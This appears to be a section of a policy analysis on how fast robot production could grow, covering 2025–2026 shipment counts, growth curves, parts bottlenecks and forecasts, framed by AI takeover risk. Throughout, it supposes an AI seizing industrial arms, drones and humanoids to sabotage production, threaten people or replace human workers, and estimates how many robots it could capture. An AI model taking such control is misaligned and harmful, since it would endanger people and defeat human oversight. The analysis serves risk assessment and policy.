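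China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world's total. The United States came second with almost 38,500. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), makers of electronics, cars, metal goods and machinery accounted for about 254,000 of China's installations.

Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one position. An AI that took control of them could sabotage car production, or continue it if people kept supplying parts, but it couldn't move the arms elsewhere. Mobile robots outnumber factory arms, though most are simple. The table combines the federation's figures, including those in its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), with estimates from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI.

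| Kind of robot | Made, sold or installed in 2025 | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer robots, mainly for household jobs | 34.2 million | 37% in a year |
| Drones | 16 million | Doubling every 33 months |
| Industrial robots | Over 600,000 | 11% in a year |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | 24% in a year |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | Doubling every 10 months |
| Humanoids | 7,000 to 16,000 | Doubling every 6 months |

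The figures for consumer and professional service robots come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the real totals are presumably higher. Nearly half of the professional robots move goods around warehouses and other sites. Drones are probably the most useful robots for an AI that wanted to threaten people, but they can't dig ore or replace a worn cable. An AI that wanted to do without human workers would need machines that can handle a wide range of objects in places built for people. This is the main reason forecasters are so interested in humanoids.

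### Why the humanoid counts disagree

The federation counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, while Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The federation counts only robots over 140 cm tall, which leaves out Unitree's popular G1, at about 130 cm. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that the federation also excludes consumer and military humanoids. The federation does include robots without legs if they look human and can work by themselves in places designed for people.

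Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The lowest is in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), which doesn't name the firm that did the counting. Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) gives the next lowest, which matches the count by the research firm Counterpoint. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, which leaves about 22,000 for the first half. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The highest count, over 40,000, is from a Chinese industry committee,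 according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

| Count | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| TechNode | 19,100 | Over 70% to industrial and commercial uses |
| Counterpoint | About 22,000 | Growth mainly in services such as shops and amusement parks |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | About 69% to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres |
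| Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000 from China alone | No breakdown |

The counts seem to be similar for the biggest companies. IDC attributes about 13,600 robots to the Chinese firms AgiBot and Unitree combined, and TechNode's figures for the same two firms add up to 14,300. If the Chinese committee's figures for them are similar, it must have counted more than 26,000 robots from other makers, while IDC counted about 11,000. The committee may have used a broader definition or included small firms that the others missed. Tao and Zhang don't give the committee's definition.

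The disagreement about use matters more, because the number of robots greeting visitors is little help in estimating how soon robots could run a mine. IDC's and TechNode's figures may conflict partly because a robot guide at a trade fair could count as either an exhibition piece or a commercial machine. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI. Carmakers were testing at most a few dozen in their plants.

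Robots are being put to more practical use. The share that IDC places in laboratories, classrooms and similar settings is down from 83.8% a year earlier. Counterpoint expects AgiBot to have nearly 1,000 robots in one Chinese chain of amusement parks by the end of 2026, and a project using Galbot's robots in pharmacies has moved from a trial to regular operation. In factories and warehouses, however, Counterpoint still finds mostly trials.

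Epoch's estimate for 2025 and Counterpoint's count for the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000 humanoids, or roughly one for every 90 industrial robots. Even if the true number is twice that, an AI that took control of them all would have fewer robots than a medium-sized army has soldiers, and most of them couldn't yet do a soldier's or an electrician's job.

### Two growth curves

Bank of America estimates that manufacturers will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. The implied growth per year is:

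(1,200,000 / 90,000)^(1/4) ≈ 1.9

World car production is about 90 million a year, or 1,000 times the 2026 figure for humanoids. The time needed to reach it at a constant rate of growth is:

ln(1,000) / ln(1.91) ≈ 10.7 years, or around 2037

ln(1,000) / ln(4) ≈ 5 years, or around 2031

Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months, the trend Denain and Rivière found for 2022 to 2025. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 was more than five times its count for the same months of 2025. The totals in the table below assume that no robots wear out.

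| Year | Output at 1.9 times a year | Total built since the start of 2026 | Output at 4 times a year | Total built since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 2028 | 330,000 | 590,000 | 1.4 million | 1.9 million |
| 2030 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 23 million | 31 million |
| 2031 | 2.3 million | 4.7 million | 92 million | 123 million |

The starting figure of 90,000 humanoids for 2026 may be too high. By Counterpoint's count, manufacturers would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter to reach it, over three times as many as in the third quarter. But if the Chinese committee is right about the first half of the year, they could easily reach 90,000. TechNode gives a projection of 60,000 for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, which implies growth of 1.7 times a year. At that rate, humanoid output would match car output around 2040. IDC expects more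 than 750,000 humanoids in 2030.

Parts will probably break the fourfold curve first. A humanoid needs precision gearboxes, called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière assume six reducers of one kind and four of another in each robot. Factories make about 3 million and 2 million of these a year, so even if every one went into a humanoid, output couldn't exceed:

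3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Denain and Rivière expect the supply of reducers to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. A doubled supply would be enough for about a million humanoids in 2028, which is below the 1.4 million on the fourfold curve but well above the number on the slower curve. More dexterous hands could reduce the number of robots this supply allows. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and widespread use of such hands might triple the number of reducers per robot.

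Growth could fall short of either curve if demand is weak. Laboratories and exhibition halls need only so many robots, so growth will depend on customers who expect a robot to be worth what it costs. In his debate with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years ago he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits slowed their spread. Repairs could slow humanoids more, since they have many more parts.

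Growth could also speed up if robots suddenly became much more useful. Denain and Rivière imagine that this happens at the end of 2027 and that buyers then want as many robots as manufacturers can make. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries, although American companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million is plausible. They assume humans run the expansion and robots don't help to build robots.

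### Converting the car industry

Other writers expect much faster growth because they drop those two assumptions or start from a bigger industrial base. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, begins with the weight of the world's cars. The industry makes about 90 million a year at around 1,500 kg each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If factories could turn half of that capacity over to robots, they would make:

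(90 million × 1,500 kg / 80 kg) × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year and thinks reaching that output might take less than five years, because American car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. If car factories couldn't be used, production would take about 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, assuming it doubled every year. Todd guesses that help from a superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a related 80,000 Hours article, gives a more cautious range of 100 million to a billion robots a year from converted car plants.

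Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. By Denain and Rivière's parts list, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion reducers of one kind, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Car plants could retool to make some of them, and reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips. But most of that industry would have to start from almost nothing. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry this way during the Second World War, with enormous government spending.

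Wartime production also seems to have grown more slowly than some people remember. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed from a quick look at combat aircraft that a mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War could increase humanoid production about tenfold a year. Denain and Rivière found that after mobilisation, American fighter production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year and tank production by about 4.5. Those rates are still remarkable, and robots that could do most manual work might attract more money than any war has.

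### Robots that build robots

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman and Dwarkesh Patel discuss a scenario in which superintelligent AI directs human workers, the existing robot industry and converted car plants. In less than a year, these produce enough robots to do more physical work than all of humanity. Robots then build most of the new robots, and their number doubles within months.

Shulman supports this with a rough cost estimate. A factory owner today spreads the cost of a building over about ten years. If industry has to double in a year, each new factory must pay for itself in about that time, which makes the yearly capital cost about ten times higher. But Shulman thinks mass production, better designs and the removal of human wages could cut costs by a factor of ten or more, which would offset that increase. A robot costing around $50,000 could then do work worth several times its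 price in a year.

The conclusion depends heavily on both tenfold figures. If the savings were only threefold, each doubling would cost over three times as much as Shulman supposes and would take longer. The scenario also starts with an AI far beyond human level, so it is weak evidence about the first human-level system.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and its output were used to build more capacity. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or new technology. He finds that physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The economy grows much more slowly now because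 building extra factories is pointless without extra workers to staff them.

Binder also explains why investors would pay for the robots. If a $30,000 robot replaces workers who cost $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Even if it worked at a third of human speed and spent half its time charging or under repair, it would pay for itself in about 36 weeks, so the robots wouldn't have to be very good to attract a lot of investment.

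The yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already fully automated, and getting there takes longer. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This transition is much slower than Shulman's but faster than Denain and Rivière's.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes a similar path in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then double in number about once a year using current technology. Later, tiny machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, though the doubts about molecular nanotechnology described earlier apply to this stage. 80,000 Hours cites Forethought's argument that energy would run short before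 raw materials did. If robots were as efficient as human bodies, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them. This estimate allows for a very large number of robots but doesn't show how quickly they could be built.

| Source | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Robots become very useful at the end of 2027, and people run the factories | 5–10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030 |
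| Todd | Car factories switch to robots | About a billion a year, perhaps in under five years |
| Binder | Human-level AI can do physical work through robots | Tens of millions a year within a few years; output later doubles about yearly |
| Shulman and Patel | Superintelligent AI directs people and then robots | Robots double in less than a year, then within months |

Economists are mostly sceptical of growth on this scale. According to 80,000 Hours, their models usually treat AI as a tool that helps human workers, while models in which robots fully replace workers nearly always produce explosive growth. In one such model, from Epoch AI, total output grows 30% a year once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000, doubling every 2.6 years. This growth is much slower than in Binder's calculation but about ten times the usual rate in a rich country.

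The disagreement is therefore about whether robots can do the whole job. Binder replies that a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't matter much at first. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers for that task. This assumes the workers can move to where the task is. Lee's example of the mine in Chile suggests that some of them would be on another continent, and many would need training.

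Binder says a few years' delay while companies adopt the technology would be a "rounding error" compared with our uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That may be reasonable for an economist forecasting over a century, but the delay could matter much more for the risk of rapid takeover, because those few years could be most of the time people have to notice a problem and respond.

### Will human-level thinking come first?

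If human-level AI means intellectual ability alone, it will probably arrive before capable robots are abundant. AI already surpasses experts in parts of mathematics and programming, while humanoids number only in the tens of thousands. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts was about 2030, and Lifland's was about 2035. On the slower growth curve, manufacturers would have built about 2.4 million humanoids by the end of 2030 and 64 million by the end of 2035. A five-year delay in human-level AI could therefore increase the number of humanoids built by then more than 25-fold. Fourfold annual growth couldn't last until 2035, since it would mean building 24 billion robots that year, or about three for every living person.

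80,000 Hours describes two main views of takeoff. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve itself for 3 to 12 months inside data centres, and that robots will multiply afterwards. People who expect a slower one think AI, chips and robots will speed each other up over 5 to 20 years. In the slower case, there would be many more robots by the time AI could match people at everything, but people would also have had years of experience with them.

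The number of robots can be misleading, however, because a robot's usefulness depends partly on its software. Cotra thinks that humanoids are held back mainly by bad "brains" rather than bad bodies. If she is right, human-level AI could turn clumsy exhibition robots into useful workers with a software update, and capable robots could be abundant almost as soon as the AI arrived. Binder agrees, pointing out that factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years, and that people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work such as handling radioactive material since the late 1940s, so the hardware could do such work under intelligent control.

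Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a cut finger heals. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however clever its software. He allows that people could partly make up for poor robot hands by redesigning machines with bigger knobs. The experiments with general-purpose models support both sides, because better models have greatly improved robots' performance without new hardware, but robots still have trouble using fingers and handling soft objects.

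Lee's growth estimates are closer to the forecasters' than his pessimism suggests. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. To grow from today's roughly 50,000 humanoids to 100 million in 10 years, the total would have to multiply by about 2.1 each year, slightly faster than Bank of America expects yearly output to grow. His timeline is long mainly because he doesn't think anyone is close to building the prototype. He gives less than a 10% chance that AI will be able to sustain itself without people within 20 years.

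Lee also bases his doubts on experience with self-driving cars. He says that ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly and it seemed possible to extrapolate to 99.99%, but the remaining errors took much longer to fix than people expected. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates for household robots, but a weaker reason to expect the same delay. Waymo had to solve driving with specialised software, whereas robot makers can now use general-purpose models that are improving quickly for other reasons.

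Cotra and Lee would both track how many humanoids companies make and how good the robots' hands are, and Lee would also track the cost of repairs. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job, with a person doing the rest, so rapid growth in humanoids would suggest he was wrong. The counts for 2026 show some of that growth, but most buyers still aren't using the robots to replace workers.

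### Whether a delay would help

If the number of robots keeps growing, then the later the first human-level AI arrives, the more robots there will be. This could matter even if the AI never becomes superintelligent. Karnofsky and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) both suggest that copies of a human-level AI might be enough for a takeover. With more robots, those copies would depend less on human helpers.

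A delay also gives people time to build better defences, but those defences would have to improve very quickly just to keep up. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker could capture 10% of the 2.4 million humanoids built by 2030, or 240,000. To keep the number at 240,000 among 64 million robots in 2035, defenders would have to cut the share to:

240,000 / 64,000,000 ≈ 0.4%

If there were more robots, defenders would have more of them too, so the number captured isn't the only thing that matters. But people would also have come to rely on robots, and a country that used them to run its ports and farms would be slower to switch them all off.

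Fast growth helps defenders in one respect, because a rule about the design of new robots would cover most robots within a year or two, without a recall of older ones. When output quadruples every year, three quarters of all the robots ever made are less than a year old, and when it grows by a factor of 1.9, nearly half are. The rule would have to apply in China, since IDC finds that Chinese companies make 95% of the world's humanoids.

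An early human-level AI would have few robots at first, and people would have several years to watch it before robot factories were running. But it could help design the robots and write their software, and several companies would be eager to let it. If it arrived later, it would have to use robots that people had designed and tested without it, but tens of millions of them might already exist.

Delaying AI is therefore most likely to reduce the risk if governments also limit robots or make them secure. The *AI 2040* plan proposes limits on both AI and robots. A pause on AI alone would give safety researchers more time, but robot makers could keep expanding. The growth figures are no evidence that robot security will improve at the same pace by itself.
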